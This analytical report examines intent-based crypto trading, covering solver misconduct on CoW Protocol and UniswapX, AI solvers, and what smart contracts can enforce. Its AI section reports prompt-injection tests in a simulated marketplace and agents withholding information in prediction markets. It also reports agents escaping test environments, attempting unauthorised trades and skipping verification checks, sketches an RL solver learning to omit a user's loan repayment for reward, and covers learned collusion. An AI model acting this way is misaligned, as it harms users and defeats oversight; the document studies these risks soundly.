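On CoW, a user can attach "hooks" to an order, which are extra actions that run before or after the trade. The user from the previous section who needed WETH to repay a loan could attach the repayment as a hook. If a solver makes the swap and skips the hook, it saves gas and delivers the right amount of WETH, but the user misses the midnight deadline. This defeats the purpose of the trade, and it also breaks constraint satisfaction if the instruction mentioned the loan. CoW DAO classifies intentionally skipping a hook as malicious, but cites no actual instance in its rules.

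### Trading on knowledge of the order

A solver learns what a user wants before the trade happens, so it can trade ahead of the order or tip off someone who will. In UniswapX's second version, as Yuminaga and colleagues describe it, Uniswap's servers request rough prices from a network of dealers before the user signs anything. Dealers who never fill the order still learn that it is coming and could trade on that information at another exchange.

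The user's transaction in the March 2026 disaster may have been leaked. It went through a private channel meant to hide it until it settled, but the blockchain explorer Etherscan displayed a tag that appears only when a transaction has been publicly visible beforehand. The Block cites reports that a sandwich attack earned about $9.9 million and that Titan Builder, a firm that assembles blocks, took about $34 million. Neither post-mortem fully explains these profits, and CoW was still investigating the possible leak. Even without a leak, someone would probably have collected much of the money, because the final step of the route pushed a huge order through a pool holding about $73,000, and whoever traded next could profit from the distorted price.

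Solvers can also receive value that belongs to users without trying to. The service MEV Blocker returns part of the profit that other traders make from an order. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the refunds on CoW orders went to solvers by mistake, presumably because the solver sends the settlement transaction.

### Agreeing not to compete

In 2025, CoW paid a winning solver the difference between its score and the runner-up's, up to about 0.012 ether. If the two best scores were 0.020 and 0.019, the winner would earn 0.001 ether. In *CIP-Draft*, Nikita worried that solvers could hold a private auction among themselves and submit only the winning bid. The runner-up's score would then count as zero, and the winner in this example would earn the maximum of about 0.012 ether.

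If solvers collude, CoW DAO bears the cost at first and the user's trade is unaffected. But a solver that knows it has no rival can also offer the user less, so the user no longer gets best execution. AndreaC agreed that the concern was valid but replied that a newcomer could profitably undercut any cartel that reduced surplus, as long as entry stays easy. Nikita presented the cartel as a plausible outcome, not an observed one. Competition can also weaken without collusion, as firms merge or drop out. CoW's team told Blockworks that it is not the team's role to dictate how the market consolidates.

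### Fraud, error and hacked solvers

CoW's rules repeatedly refer to "intentional" or "systematic" violations. Intent is hard to establish because prices move before settlement, so even an honest solution can break a constraint. Some honest methods break one nearly every time. One participant in the *CIP-11* discussion gave the example of a user who wants exactly 1,000 USDC for 1 ether. To be sure of having enough, the solver sells 1.001 ether and usually ends up with 1,001 USDC. These amounts differ from the reported ones, although nobody has lost anything.

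Repetition is poor evidence of intent when the solver is a program. A human trader who makes the same profitable mistake fifty times is probably cheating, but a program may do so because of a bug. Better evidence would be a benefit to the solver, or a pattern that continues after someone has pointed it out. The same thread discussed charging solvers for the measured harm regardless of intent, though some objected that solvers could then pay to treat users unfairly.

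A solver can also act against an instruction because it has been hacked, in which case the firm running it may be a victim along with the users. After attackers exploited a solver called Barter, CoW DAO proposed taking the loss from Barter's bond and letting it rejoin once the repayments were complete.

### What the blockchain records

| Action | Who gains | Level it breaks | Trace on-chain |
|---|---|---|---|
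| Changing a term | The solver, or nobody if it is a mistake | Constraint satisfaction | The term as executed, but not the user's words |
| Keeping the surplus | The solver | Best execution | The amount delivered, but not the best alternative |
| Moving surplus | Another user or a pool | Best execution | All the orders in the batch and what each received |
| Overpromising | The solver | Best execution | The result, but not necessarily the quote or bid |
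| Winning and not submitting | Often nobody | Best execution, or the deadline | None |
| Leaving out an attached action | The solver, which saves gas | Constraint satisfaction or fit with purpose | A missing step, visible to anyone who has the full order |
| Trading on knowledge of the order | The solver or whoever it tells | Best execution | Suspicious trades nearby, but not the leak |
| Agreeing not to compete | The solvers | Best execution | None |

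Moving surplus leaves the best evidence, since both sides of the transfer appear in one transaction, but even then the alerts went unread for a time. Solver E left no evidence on the blockchain. A failed transaction would have appeared there as a "revert", but Solver E never sent one, so only CoW's own auction records showed that a better route had existed. A cartel would be even harder to detect, because the bids its members withheld would not appear in those records either.

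Sometimes it isn't clear which solver filled an order. Zhang considered 1inch Fusion as a second comparison for CoW but dropped it because Dune, a public database of blockchain activity, didn't clearly identify the solver for each order.

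## What changes when the solver is an AI system?

The blockchain doesn't record what kind of program chose a route, so outsiders can't tell how much of today's solving is done by learned models. Some firms may well use them privately. Liz Martin of the exchange Coinbase told Ang that algorithmic traders "have been using machine learning forever". But there seems to be no published study of AI solvers in a live market. Xia and colleagues reviewed 118 academic papers and report that nobody has systematically studied AI agents as either writers or solvers of intents.

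### Optimisers and agents

Most publicly visible agents work on the user's side. The exchanges OKX, Binance and Bybit all offer agentic trading features, according to Ang. Xia and colleagues point to Olas, a platform with more than 4,000 deployed agents, and to Maiga, which uses the language model GPT-4o to trade on the BNB Chain blockchain. These agents act on-chain, which is different from competing for other people's orders in an auction. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* also predicts a "bounded execution assistant" in the near term rather than an autonomous trader.

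*Hybrid Genetic Algorithm for Optimal User Order Routing* describes a conventional optimiser that does a solver's job. Each candidate solution splits the order among up to three paths through the pools and sets the share each path carries. The program starts with 64 candidates, simulates each trade, and scores it on the user's surplus, gas, how much the result might vary, and other risks. It stops selecting and recombining candidates after about half a second because the auction allows roughly two seconds. It then compares its best route with one from a simpler fixed method and submits whichever gives the user more surplus.

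In 420 simulated orders, this approach gained between 0.40 and 9.82 ether over the simpler methods on small and medium orders, depending on the type of order, but did worse on large orders spread over many pools. It won 74% of the time when gas prices were low and 33% when they were high. The gains look too large to carry over to ordinary trading, since an average CoW trade is worth only about 3 ether and the fixed method found a route in just 64% of cases. The paper claims no improvement on the live market. It mentions learned models only as future work, where they might tune the search or decide when to use it.

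A language model is more likely to take over the work around this inner search, such as reading the instruction, asking for quotes and choosing between them, than the search itself. The search tests thousands of candidates a second, so a language model would be a poor replacement for it.

The two kinds of program also get their aims differently. Somebody wrote the genetic algorithm's aims as formulas that a reviewer can read, whereas a language model's behaviour comes from its training and from whatever text it receives. Xia and colleagues note that a rule-based bot can be proved to match its specification, but current proof systems can't do this for a model with 13 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, falls in between because a person writes the reward but not the behaviour that the program learns.

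### Misreading the words

A language model usually returns an answer even when it can't interpret an instruction, whereas a form would reject the entry. Suppose ether trades at 2,885 dollars and a user writes "sell half my ether when it's back at 3,000". If the model misses the condition, it sells immediately, and the exchange contract treats the sale as valid.

DL News reports that Nick Emmons, who runs the AI company Allora Labs, asked an agent to trade some crypto into US dollars, and that it began trading a different asset instead. Emmons says such behaviour is common, but he gives no error rate, and his company sells a remedy.

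The nearest controlled experiment concerns restaurants and building contractors. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which one set of agents bought things for customers and another set represented businesses. A customer's agent received a request in plain words, such as a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It had to search, ask questions, compare offers and pay. The researchers scored each purchase as

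$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $P$ is the price and $V$ is what the order is worth to the customer, set at twice its average price. $F$ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If the meal costs 10 dollars, which is also its average price, a correct purchase scores 10 and one without the live music scores −10. This is as strict as equation 6, and it also counts the price.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total score for customers. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced that score by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A smaller model, Qwen3-14b, sometimes stopped before paying or bought things indiscriminately.

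These scores don't separate misreading from poor searching or a bad choice between offers, so they can't provide an error rate for swaps. A swap also has fewer vague terms than a night out, though a misplaced decimal point costs more. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. An agent that copes with three options may do much worse with a hundred, and this result is the most likely to carry over to swaps because a token can easily have a hundred pools.

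### Pursuing the score

A learned solver can interpret an instruction correctly and still optimise for something else. Suppose a firm trains one by reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the auction payment minus gas. While trying actions at random, the solver leaves out a loan repayment that the user attached to the order. The trade uses less gas and the reward goes up, so the solver learns to leave out repayments. The market's penalty for leaving them out prevents this only if the training included that penalty.

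Conventional optimisers can go wrong in a similar way, which may be how surplus moved from users to pools on CoW in 2025. But a reviewer can read a conventional optimiser's formula for total surplus and see that it doesn't account for who receives the surplus, whereas with a learned solver the reviewer has to infer this omission from its trades.

In the closest experiment, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), language models traded in a prediction market, where traders bet on future events, and could post public messages. In 99% of markets, the agents on average withheld information, and their public messages were much shorter than their private reasoning and had little to do with it. They weren't very skilled at deceiving each other. In rounds 3 and 6 they stopped, as if the game were about to end, and then started again.

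The pricing rule in these markets is mathematically equivalent to one that decentralised exchanges use, so the setting is fairly close. However, the researchers had told the agents to maximise their payoff in current and future rounds. The agents withheld information in pursuit of that payoff, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent told to serve a user would abandon that aim. The result is more relevant if a firm gives its language-model solver a profit goal, as it might well do.

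Agents have also exceeded their authority when their developers had given them no such goal. Ang reports that OpenAI and Anthropic agents escaped their test environments. Citing the research lab Transluce, Ang also reports that agents repeatedly tried to submit trades on the crypto exchange Quidax on 19 and 20 September 2026, but the trades failed. These incidents do not show how often a model would exceed its authority while filling a user's order.

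### Text from counterparties

A conventional solver reads a pool's balances and does not use the token's name. A language-model agent may read text written by other people, such as the token's name, the project's website and messages from dealers. Someone who wants the agent to trade with them can insert text that looks like a command from its operator, which is known as prompt injection.

Bansal and colleagues tested this by changing the descriptions of some businesses to include false awards, invented reviews, or warnings of food poisoning at competitors. Other descriptions included fake system instructions that either ordered agents to choose that business or announced an emergency at its rivals.

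The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although the emergency message had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the fake instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. Xia and colleagues mention a related failure in another experiment, where agents meant to verify each other's identity occasionally agreed to skip the check.

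An honest counterparty can also gain an advantage by answering quickly. Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference, but it still chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third only 13.3%. These rates don't measure how much money users lose to this habit, because taking the first of several equally good offers does no harm. But the researchers suspect that the habit helps explain why longer lists led to worse purchases, since more of the early offers were poor.

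In the running example, suppose an agent requests quotes and receives one for 0.512 WETH, then one for 0.520 WETH a second later. If it accepts the first, the user loses 0.008 WETH, or about 23 dollars. The slippage clause won't catch this, because the agent accepted the lower quote.

This evidence applies to agents that read messages and collect quotes, but much less to a solver that only processes numbers. In a batch auction, the order in which bids arrive shouldn't matter. Neither the agents nor the businesses in the simulation learned from experience. In a real market, dishonest token issuers could keep rewriting their text until something worked, so the better models' resistance may not last.

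### Learning to keep prices up

Two learned solvers can each discover, without communicating, that bidding less aggressively earns more. The best-known experiment on this in financial markets is in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025). Two learning traders both know an asset's true value. In each period they decide how much to trade, other people trade at random, and a market maker sets the price based on the total. A trader who trades more gets a larger share of the profit but moves the price against both traders.

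Each trader uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table of estimates $Q(s, x)$ of how much profit an action $x$ will bring in a situation $s$, now and later. After each period it updates one entry:

$$Q_{new}(s,x) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{old}(s,x) + \alpha\left[\pi + \rho \max_{x'} Q_{old}(s',x')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the trader's latest profit, $s'$ is the next situation, $\rho$ is the weight on future profit (0.95), and $\alpha$ is the weight on new experience (0.01). The situation consists of the last price, the asset's last value and its current value. The trader chooses mostly at random at first and gradually shifts to the action with the highest estimate.

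To measure the outcome, Dou and colleagues compare the profit from the learned behaviour, $\pi^C$, with the profit from ordinary competition, $\pi^N$, and from a perfect cartel, $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi^C - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

With little random trading and plenty of investors who don't react to news, the average over 1,000 simulations was about 0.75, meaning the traders' profits were three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. But if price impact stays the same, the model's formulas imply that a two-member cartel earns only 12.5% more than two competitors, so 0.75 corresponds to roughly 9% more profit.

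The traders reached this result in two ways. In calm markets, they learned a form of punishment. They traded cautiously as long as the last price move was moderate, but a large move, which suggested that someone had traded aggressively, made them trade aggressively for a while. In noisy markets, the cause was a flaw in learning. When aggressive trading sometimes led to a large loss through bad luck, the program lowered its estimate of that action's value and rarely tried it again. A lucky gain distorted the estimates for less time, because the program repeated the action and corrected the error. Both traders therefore became too cautious, and both benefited.

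Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion when the Wharton paper rules out agreement, communication and intent. The objection to the word is fair, especially where the law requires an agreement. The distinction matters less to a user, who gets a worse price either way.

The experiment's results don't transfer directly to solvers. Its traders exploit private information, while solvers bid to fill an order. It also uses only two traders, while about 22 solvers are active on CoW on a typical day, and the paper reports that collusion weakens as the number of traders grows. UniswapX is closer to the experiment, since two market makers handled over 90% of its volume in an earlier study. Learning took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one CoW batch every 30 seconds, 20 million periods would take 19 years, although firms can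 train their programs in simulated markets first.

Newer algorithms may need much less time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) simulated two sellers that set prices and saw only market prices and their own profits. They could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, which would be about 17 days of CoW batches. In 36% of simulations, the sellers learned punishments strong enough to make a single price cut unprofitable. But undercutting is more tempting for solvers, because a solver that outbids its rival wins the whole order. In the simulations, customers responded gradually to price, so a seller that undercut its rival won only some of them.

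Competing solvers can also fail together without colluding. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents running the same underlying model may make the same errors. Suppose each of five solvers misses the best route 20% of the time. All five miss it on about one in 3,000 orders if their errors are independent, but on one in five if they rely on the same model and make identical errors.

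### Does the solver's nature matter if the results are good?

There is a good argument that nothing changes when the solver is an AI system. A user who receives 0.520 WETH when the best route yields 0.520 has no reason to care whether a person, a formula or a language model found the route. Equation 6 likewise depends only on the state of the ledger afterwards. Checking only results also lets a firm keep its model private, and it avoids holding AI systems to a higher standard than people. According to DL News, a human trader, Jérôme Kerviel, lost Société Générale about 7.2 billion dollars through unauthorised trades.

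The argument works for any part of the instruction that somebody can check. Xia and colleagues class solver faithfulness among the properties that a protocol's logic can't enforce alone, because it also depends on incentives. That seems too pessimistic about a minimum of 0.50 WETH, which a settlement contract enforces, but right about whether a better route existed or whether the user needed the money by midnight. On those points, the user has to rely on how they expect the solver to behave, which depends on what kind of solver it is.

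A solver's good record helps users judge whether it will follow their instructions, but only while the solver stays the same and new orders resemble the old ones. A firm can replace its model overnight and keep the same name. It can also replace its staff or its code, so using AI changes this problem only in degree, but small changes to a learned model can be harder to review than changes to a formula.

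Partial checks can also shape what a solver learns. If training penalises every delivery below 0.5174 WETH and lets the solver keep anything above it, the solver will learn to deliver 0.5174 even when 0.520 is available, unless a competitor forces it higher. The user loses only about 7.50 dollars on that difference, because most of the instruction was carefully translated into a form that a contract can test.

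## Which parts of an instruction can a smart contract enforce?

A settlement contract can enforce a condition if it can check that condition while the transaction runs. For this check, it can use only the signed order, the transaction itself and the current state of its own blockchain. The contract can enforce most of the instruction in the running example, provided that someone has translated it properly.

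### The running instruction, clause by clause

| Part of the instruction | What the contract tests | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user agreed to it | The signature fits the order and the user's address | The user signed without reading |
| 1,500 USDC for WETH | Token addresses and the amount taken | The order names a worthless token called WETH |
| At least 0.50 WETH | The amount paid out | The signed minimum is too low |
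| At most 0.5% slippage | Nothing beyond the minimum | The quote behind the minimum was poor |
| Today | The block's timestamp against the expiry time | Wrong time zone, or a needless wait |
| Gas under 20 gwei | Usually nothing | The transaction pays more |
| Only once (implied) | A record of orders already filled | The user signs two orders by mistake |

The signature test covers every field at once. The user's wallet computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the order and signs it. The contract recomputes the hash from the order that the solver submits, so if the solver has changed even one digit, the signature no longer matches. Many of these markets use EIP-712, an Ethereum standard for signing structured data, which lets the wallet show the user labelled fields. In the doctoral thesis *Formal Modeling and Liquidity Improvement in DeFi*, Renieri (2026) credits the format with reducing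 misunderstandings and phishing. But a user who doesn't know the real WETH's address could still sign an order for a fake token.

The contract checks that the amount paid out is at least the signed minimum, which should be 0.5174 WETH if the quote was 0.520 WETH. It has no record of the quote, so it can't check the 0.5% slippage limit separately.

The contract records each order it has filled and rejects repeats, because a signature can be copied. Otherwise, a solver could submit the same order again an hour later and sell another 1,500 USDC, if the user's approval covers that much. Of the six protocols that Renieri compares, only CoW Protocol and 1inch Fusion+ natively let solvers fill an order in parts. When an order is filled in parts, the contract has to record the amount filled so far and check each new part against the remainder.

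A contract could in principle enforce the gas clause, because Ethereum lets a contract read the gas price of the transaction that called it. CoW's order has no field for this clause, though a sample intent that Renieri gives for SUAVE, a design by the research firm Flashbots, does include a gas limit. Checking the gas price would protect the user less than it seems to, since a solver can keep the official price low by paying a block builder directly.

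### How a failed test undoes the trade

The network keeps a transaction's changes only if the whole transaction succeeds. Suppose a solver's transaction takes 1,500 USDC from the user, sells it in two pools and returns 0.515 WETH. This is below the 0.5174 minimum, so the contract stops with an error and the network discards everything the transaction did, including the trades in the pools. Developers call this reverting. The user still has the USDC, but the solver, which sent the transaction, pays for the gas it used. Because a failed check undoes the trades, the contract doesn't need to check the route, only the amount that arrives at the end.

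Orders in the same transaction succeed or fail together. ERC-7521, a draft standard for accounts that are themselves smart contracts, lets a solver interleave steps from several intents. In Renieri's example, the user's first step runs, then the solver's only step, then the user's second step. The first could release the USDC, the second make the trade, and the third confirm that the WETH arrived. If the confirmation fails, the network undoes all three. If the transaction includes several users' orders, one user's failed condition cancels everyone's trade, and the solver has to try again without that order.

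A revert can't undo an earlier transaction. If an agent deposits ether as collateral in one transaction and fails to borrow against it in the next, the deposit stays in place. Equation 6 applies to a whole sequence of transactions, so a contract can enforce it all at once only if the sequence can be combined into a single transaction.

### Prices elsewhere and words left out

A contract can read the balances of public pools on its own blockchain, and could compare the solver's result with what a few of those pools would have given. It can't read Coinbase's order book or a dealer's private offer, and searching hundreds of routes on-chain would cost more in gas fees than most trades could save. An oracle, a service that posts outside information to the blockchain, can supply some of the missing prices, but then the user depends on the oracle.

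The comparison is also easy to manipulate, because a solver can trade in the reference pool just before the contract reads the price. Renieri describes such an attack on Cheese Bank, a lending service. The attacker borrowed ether through a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction, and used it to push up a price in a Uniswap pool. Cheese Bank valued the attacker's collateral at the inflated price and lent dollar tokens against it. A solver would instead push the reference price down, so that a poor delivery looked acceptable.

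The user's words never reach the contract. If the user asks for at least 2,500 USDC and an agent enters zero as the minimum in its call to an exchange, the exchange will execute the trade at any price. *Intent2Tx* (Pan et al.) notes that protocols use different function signatures for similar operations, so a translator that writes a correct call for one exchange may still write an incorrect one for another.

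### Orders that cross to another blockchain

Suppose the user holds USDC on Ethereum but wants the WETH on Arbitrum, a cheaper blockchain. A contract on Ethereum can't look up whether the WETH arrived, because Arbitrum keeps a separate ledger. ERC-7683, a draft standard from Uniswap Labs and the cross-chain service Across, gives such orders a common format. In the version that Renieri describes, an order would go roughly like this:

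1. The user signs an order that names the settlement contract, the starting blockchain, a number that prevents reuse and two deadlines, one for opening the order and one for filling it. A free-form field holds the tokens, amounts and destination.
2. A solver submits the order on Ethereum, where the contract tests the signature and the first deadline and takes the USDC.
3. The solver delivers WETH to the user on Arbitrum from its own stock.
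4. A messenger reports the delivery to the contract on Ethereum.
5. The contract pays the USDC to the solver.

The user's protection depends on the fourth step. The contract can check that a report came from the messenger its developers chose, but it has no other evidence of what happened on Arbitrum. A false report could let the solver collect 1,500 USDC without delivering any WETH, and every test on Ethereum would still pass. If the report gets lost, the solver doesn't get the USDC despite having delivered the WETH.

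ERC-7683 doesn't specify who the messenger should be. As Renieri describes it, the interface has one function for opening an order and another for stating what each side gives and receives, and each implementation supplies its own settlement logic. Two services can therefore both follow the standard but require users to trust quite different parties. Across relies on UMA, an "optimistic" oracle, which accepts a claim unless somebody disputes it in time. Its users need at least one honest observer watching both blockchains, and a dispute process that reaches the right answer. Other services use a network of computers that carry messages between blockchains, and their users have to trust that not too many of those computers are dishonest. Xia and colleagues count two trusted parties for ERC-7683, besides the blockchain itself.

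An honest attempt can also fail in more ways. Renieri lists missing approvals on the first blockchain, blocklisted tokens on the second, and bridges (services that move tokens between blockchains) that run out of funds or time out. If the attempt fails after the second step, the user's USDC is already in the contract, and getting it back depends on the implementation's refund rules.

### Does faithfulness rest on penalties alone?

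Xia and colleagues examined four draft standards for intents: ERC-7521, ERC-7683, ERC-7806 and ERC-7845. ERC-7806 is designed for ordinary accounts and has one party solve the intent, pass on the transaction and pay its gas. ERC-7845 defines an interface through which AI systems, among others, can submit intents, including ones in natural language. None of the four provides a cryptographic proof that the solver's transactions satisfied the intent. Xia and colleagues conclude that equation 6 "currently rests entirely on economic penalties" and that protocol logic alone can't enforce it. They treat it as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that deals with writing rules for self-interested people. They classify permission limits, however, as something a blockchain can enforce by itself.

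But a minimum of 0.5174 WETH can be rewritten as a permission limit. The permission policy $\mathcal{P}$ in their model takes an agent $a$, a transaction $t$ and the current state $s$, and returns "allow" or "deny". Blockchains are deterministic, so those inputs are enough to work out what the transaction would do. A policy can therefore be

$$\mathcal{P}(a, t, s) = \text{deny} \quad \text{if } c(s, s') = \text{false for some } c \in C_{obs}$$

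where $s'$ is the state that the transaction would produce if nothing stopped it, and $C_{obs}$ is the set of constraints that a contract can observe. Under Xia and colleagues' own rule for permissions, a denied transaction must leave the ledger unchanged, which is exactly what a revert does.

If the contract has no bugs, the solver does its work in one transaction, and the user's approval doesn't let anyone take the tokens by another route, then every settled order satisfies all the constraints in $C_{obs}$, however badly the solver behaves. This guarantee doesn't rely on penalties. The user doesn't need a proof of the solver's honesty either, because the computers that maintain the ledger run the transaction and compute the result themselves.

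Xia and colleagues are still right about the rest of equation 6. The equation requires that the user receive the WETH, which is a liveness property, whereas a permission limit only rules out bad trades, which is a safety property. A contract does nothing until somebody sends it a transaction, so if no solver sends one, the user still holds 1,500 USDC at midnight and no test has failed. A contract can hold a solver's deposit and pay it to the user after a missed deadline, but that again penalises the solver without making the trade happen.

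Nor can a contract find the best price. Renieri's model chooses the winning solver for an intent $I$ by

$$S^*_I = \arg\max_{S \,\in\, Eligible(I)} F_I(plan_S)$$

where $F_I$ measures the benefit to the user and $Eligible(I)$ contains the solvers that submitted a plan. (If two plans are equally good, the earlier one wins.) A contract could carry out this comparison, but the maximum covers only the submitted plans, while best execution requires the maximum over all available routes. If a single solver submits a single mediocre plan, that plan wins.

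The contract also can't recover a constraint the translator left out. Equation 6 covers the whole instruction, so a single missing or unobservable constraint makes Xia and colleagues' claim literally true. But their classification is too coarse to help a market designer much, since the designer can often make a condition enforceable by writing it down.

### A model and a language for richer orders

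Renieri's model sets out what an acceptable plan is. The plan must:

- deliver at least what the intent requires
- run in order with the balances and pools that exist
- never take a balance below zero
- avoid conflicts with other plans
- finish before the deadline
- carry every signature it needs
- use only supported tokens and venues

The rest of the model consists of rules that say when the market can move from one state to the next. Under the rule for a swap, a user who pays $v_0$ into a pool with balances $r_0$ and $r_1$ receives

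$$v_1 = \frac{r_1 \cdot v_0}{r_0 + v_0}$$

and the swap goes ahead only if $v_1$ is at least the required minimum. If a winning plan turns out not to work at settlement, the market drops that plan and returns the intent to the order book for the next round. Other users' trades still go through, which is kinder to them than ERC-7521's all-or-nothing bundle.

One of the worked examples is meant to show this. A user offers 2 units of one token for at least 3 of another. An earlier trade in the same round has changed the pool's balances from 100 and 200 to 103 and 194.17. The thesis gives an output of 1.05, so the trade is cancelled. But its formula gives 194.17 × 2 / (103 + 2), or about 3.70, so the trade should have gone through. The calculation appears to have swapped the two balances. The error doesn't affect the rules, though running them as a program would have caught it.

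A more serious limitation is that Renieri assumes honest solvers, whose plans correctly implement what users asked for. The model is therefore a good description of what a settlement system should check, but it doesn't show how much a dishonest solver could get away with. It also treats a cross-chain swap as one step that happens on both blockchains or on neither. The real process is more complicated, as Renieri acknowledges, and a revert on Arbitrum can't undo a payment on Ethereum.

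OmniIntent, Pan and colleagues' system, is meant to widen the range of instructions that users can write precisely. Each statement in its language has an action, an optional trigger and optional constraints. The actions include transfers, swaps, loans, staking and trades in NFTs (tokens that each represent a unique item). Triggers and constraints can refer to balances, prices, slippage, fees and times, joined by "and" or "or". An instruction to sell ether once it is back at 3,000 dollars becomes a price trigger followed by a swap. The gas clause, which CoW's order can't include, can be written as a fee limit. Pan and colleagues expect a form or a language model to write this code for beginners, and an experienced user could read it over.

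To test the language, Pan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the language's grammar and 4,050 instructions to translate. Their parser accepted 3,629 of the translations, or 89.6%. The rate was 98.8% for swaps and 81.5% for plain transfers, but only 59.6% for NFT purchases and 47.9% for NFT sales. They attribute the low NFT rates to differences between NFT markets.

These figures measure whether the output was a valid program, not whether it meant the same as the instruction. If GPT-4o had written a minimum of 0.48 WETH instead of 0.50, the program would still have counted as a success. The test set may also have been too easy. The researchers used GPT-4o to expand an existing collection of user requests, so the model was partly translating its own phrasing.

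A compiler then turns the program into signed transactions. It runs in an enclave, a sealed-off area of a processor, and uses its own account, which the user authorises in advance to spend their tokens. Some instructions stay vague even in OmniIntent's language, such as a request to stake at "low risk". The compiler passes these to a decision module, which may be a language model. The module picks a staking service, but "low risk" never becomes a condition that can be checked afterwards.

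Not all the constraints that are written down end up in a contract. OmniIntent's feasibility checker only simulates each transaction, together with other pending ones in various orders. In tests with scripted traffic on a private blockchain, it was 99.2% accurate, compared with 83.6% for a simpler check that ignored pending transactions. Each prediction took about a quarter of a second. The checker can give useful warnings, but the market can move after the simulation. A slippage limit can go into the call to the exchange as a minimum output, which the exchange will enforce. In Pan and colleagues' example of an investment fund, one constraint allows staking only while ether is above 4,000 dollars. An ordinary call to stake tokens has no place for such a condition, so the transaction could still run if the price fell below 4,000 just beforehand.

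OmniIntent also sends independent transactions in parallel, which made a set of 50 up to 7.3 times faster and a set of 100 about 5.4 times faster. If a transaction fails, the system skips those that depend on it but does not reverse those that have already run. The fund could therefore convert its USDC to another dollar token for a deposit that never happens.

### Limits on the agent's wallet

When an agent builds its own transactions, there may be no settlement contract with a copy of the user's terms. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes putting the checks in the wallet. In this design, TIVA, a wallet contract controls the money and pays only if the agent shows that the user authorised the payment.

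A user can authorise an agent by signing a mandate in advance for a particular task. In Acharya's example, the mandate allows an agent to buy up to three units of an item, at 100 dollars each, from a named vendor before a certain date. For continuing tasks, the user can instead set up a policy contract that, for example, allows 10 USDC a day for cloud services and requires manual approval for anything more. A payment that fails the check doesn't go through, and the user can revoke the agent's authority at any time. For the running instruction, a mandate could require at least 0.5174 WETH in return for the 1,500 USDC. An agent that wrote 0.48 into its transaction could then not complete a trade at that price.

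An agent can make a payment that the user permitted but did not intend, such as buying three units of the item when it needs one. Acharya's claim that the agent can't make a payment the user "did not intend or permit" is therefore defensible only for "permit", and Acharya acknowledges that an agent can still behave undesirably within its permitted scope. The contract can confirm that 300 dollars went to the vendor's address, but not what the vendor put in the parcel.

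Under a daily policy, a thief who steals the agent's key can spend up to the limit, contrary to Acharya's claim that the thief gains no authority without the user's signature. The claim is also doubtful for mandates, because the agent may store them itself and the thief could take them along with the key. Acharya's analysis is qualitative and a prototype is still future work, so there are no measurements of how much gas the checks would use or how often they would block a legitimate payment.

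Simpler limits of this kind already exist as session keys, which are temporary keys that a smart-contract account accepts only for restricted purposes, such as spending up to 1,000 USDC before Friday. ERC-6900, one of the standards that Xia and colleagues review, lets developers add session keys and spending limits to an account as modules. Since Ethereum's Pectra upgrade, ordinary accounts can run contract code too. Such limits are useful for AI agents because they apply whatever the model outputs, even after a prompt injection. But they only cap the damage, so an agent allowed to spend 1,000 USDC a day could still waste all of it.

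These limits can also fail because of errors in the account's code. Xia and colleagues report that an audit by the security firm Quantstamp found two high-severity flaws in an account of this modular type. The first let someone with a session key exceed its spending limit and drain the account, because the check ran before the payments and did not allow for changes between calls. As a simplified illustration, suppose the limit is 1,000 USDC and an agent bundles three payments of 900 USDC. If the account checks each payment against the same outdated total, all three pass and the agent spends 2,700 USDC. The second flaw was a mistake in how the account stored permissions, which gave every session key the same ones. A key created for small purchases could then do whatever the most powerful key could.

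Xia and colleagues don't mention any thefts, and audits are meant to find such flaws before thieves do. But the first flaw breaks their rule that a forbidden action must stay impossible even when an agent combines permitted ones. They say no tools yet exist to prove that a combination of modules obeys such a rule. One approach they suggest is model checking, in which a program searches the possible sequences of calls for one that breaks the limit. This would suit the spending-limit flaw well, since no single payment would have revealed it.

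## Do competition and penalties keep solvers faithful?

A contract can guarantee the user the signed minimum of 0.5174 WETH, but not the 0.520 WETH the best route would yield. To get more than the minimum, the user depends on rival solvers bidding higher and on somebody penalising a solver that delivers too little. CoW Protocol relies on both and publishes its rules in enough detail to work out what they reward.

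### Paying the winner for beating its rivals

CoW's auction scores proposals mainly by the user's surplus and pays the winner for the margin by which it beats the others. Let $V$ be the largest surplus a solver could deliver without losing money, $s$ the surplus it bids, and $s_2$ the best rival bid. A solver that wins keeps $V - s$ from the trade and receives $s - s_2$ from the protocol, so its profit is

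$$(V - s) + (s - s_2) = V - s_2$$

The solver's own bid cancels out of its payoff. Bidding below $V$, the most it can deliver, gains nothing and may lose the order, while bidding above $V$ risks a loss. The solver therefore does best by bidding $V$, as in a second-price auction.

This works only while the protocol pays the whole margin. According to CoW Protocol's *Solver rewards*, the payment on Ethereum can't exceed half the protocol's fee on the trades. CoW DAO tied the cap to fees in the reform of December 2025 and added a fee of 2 basis points (0.02%) of volume. If the order carries no other protocol fee, the cap is 1 basis point of volume, or 15 cents on the running instruction.

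Suppose the best solver can deliver 0.520 WETH and the runner-up bids 0.518. The margin is worth almost 6 dollars, but the protocol pays the best solver only 15 cents of it. The solver would earn more by bidding just above 0.518 and keeping the difference. It can't see the rival's bid, so it has to guess how low it can bid and still win.

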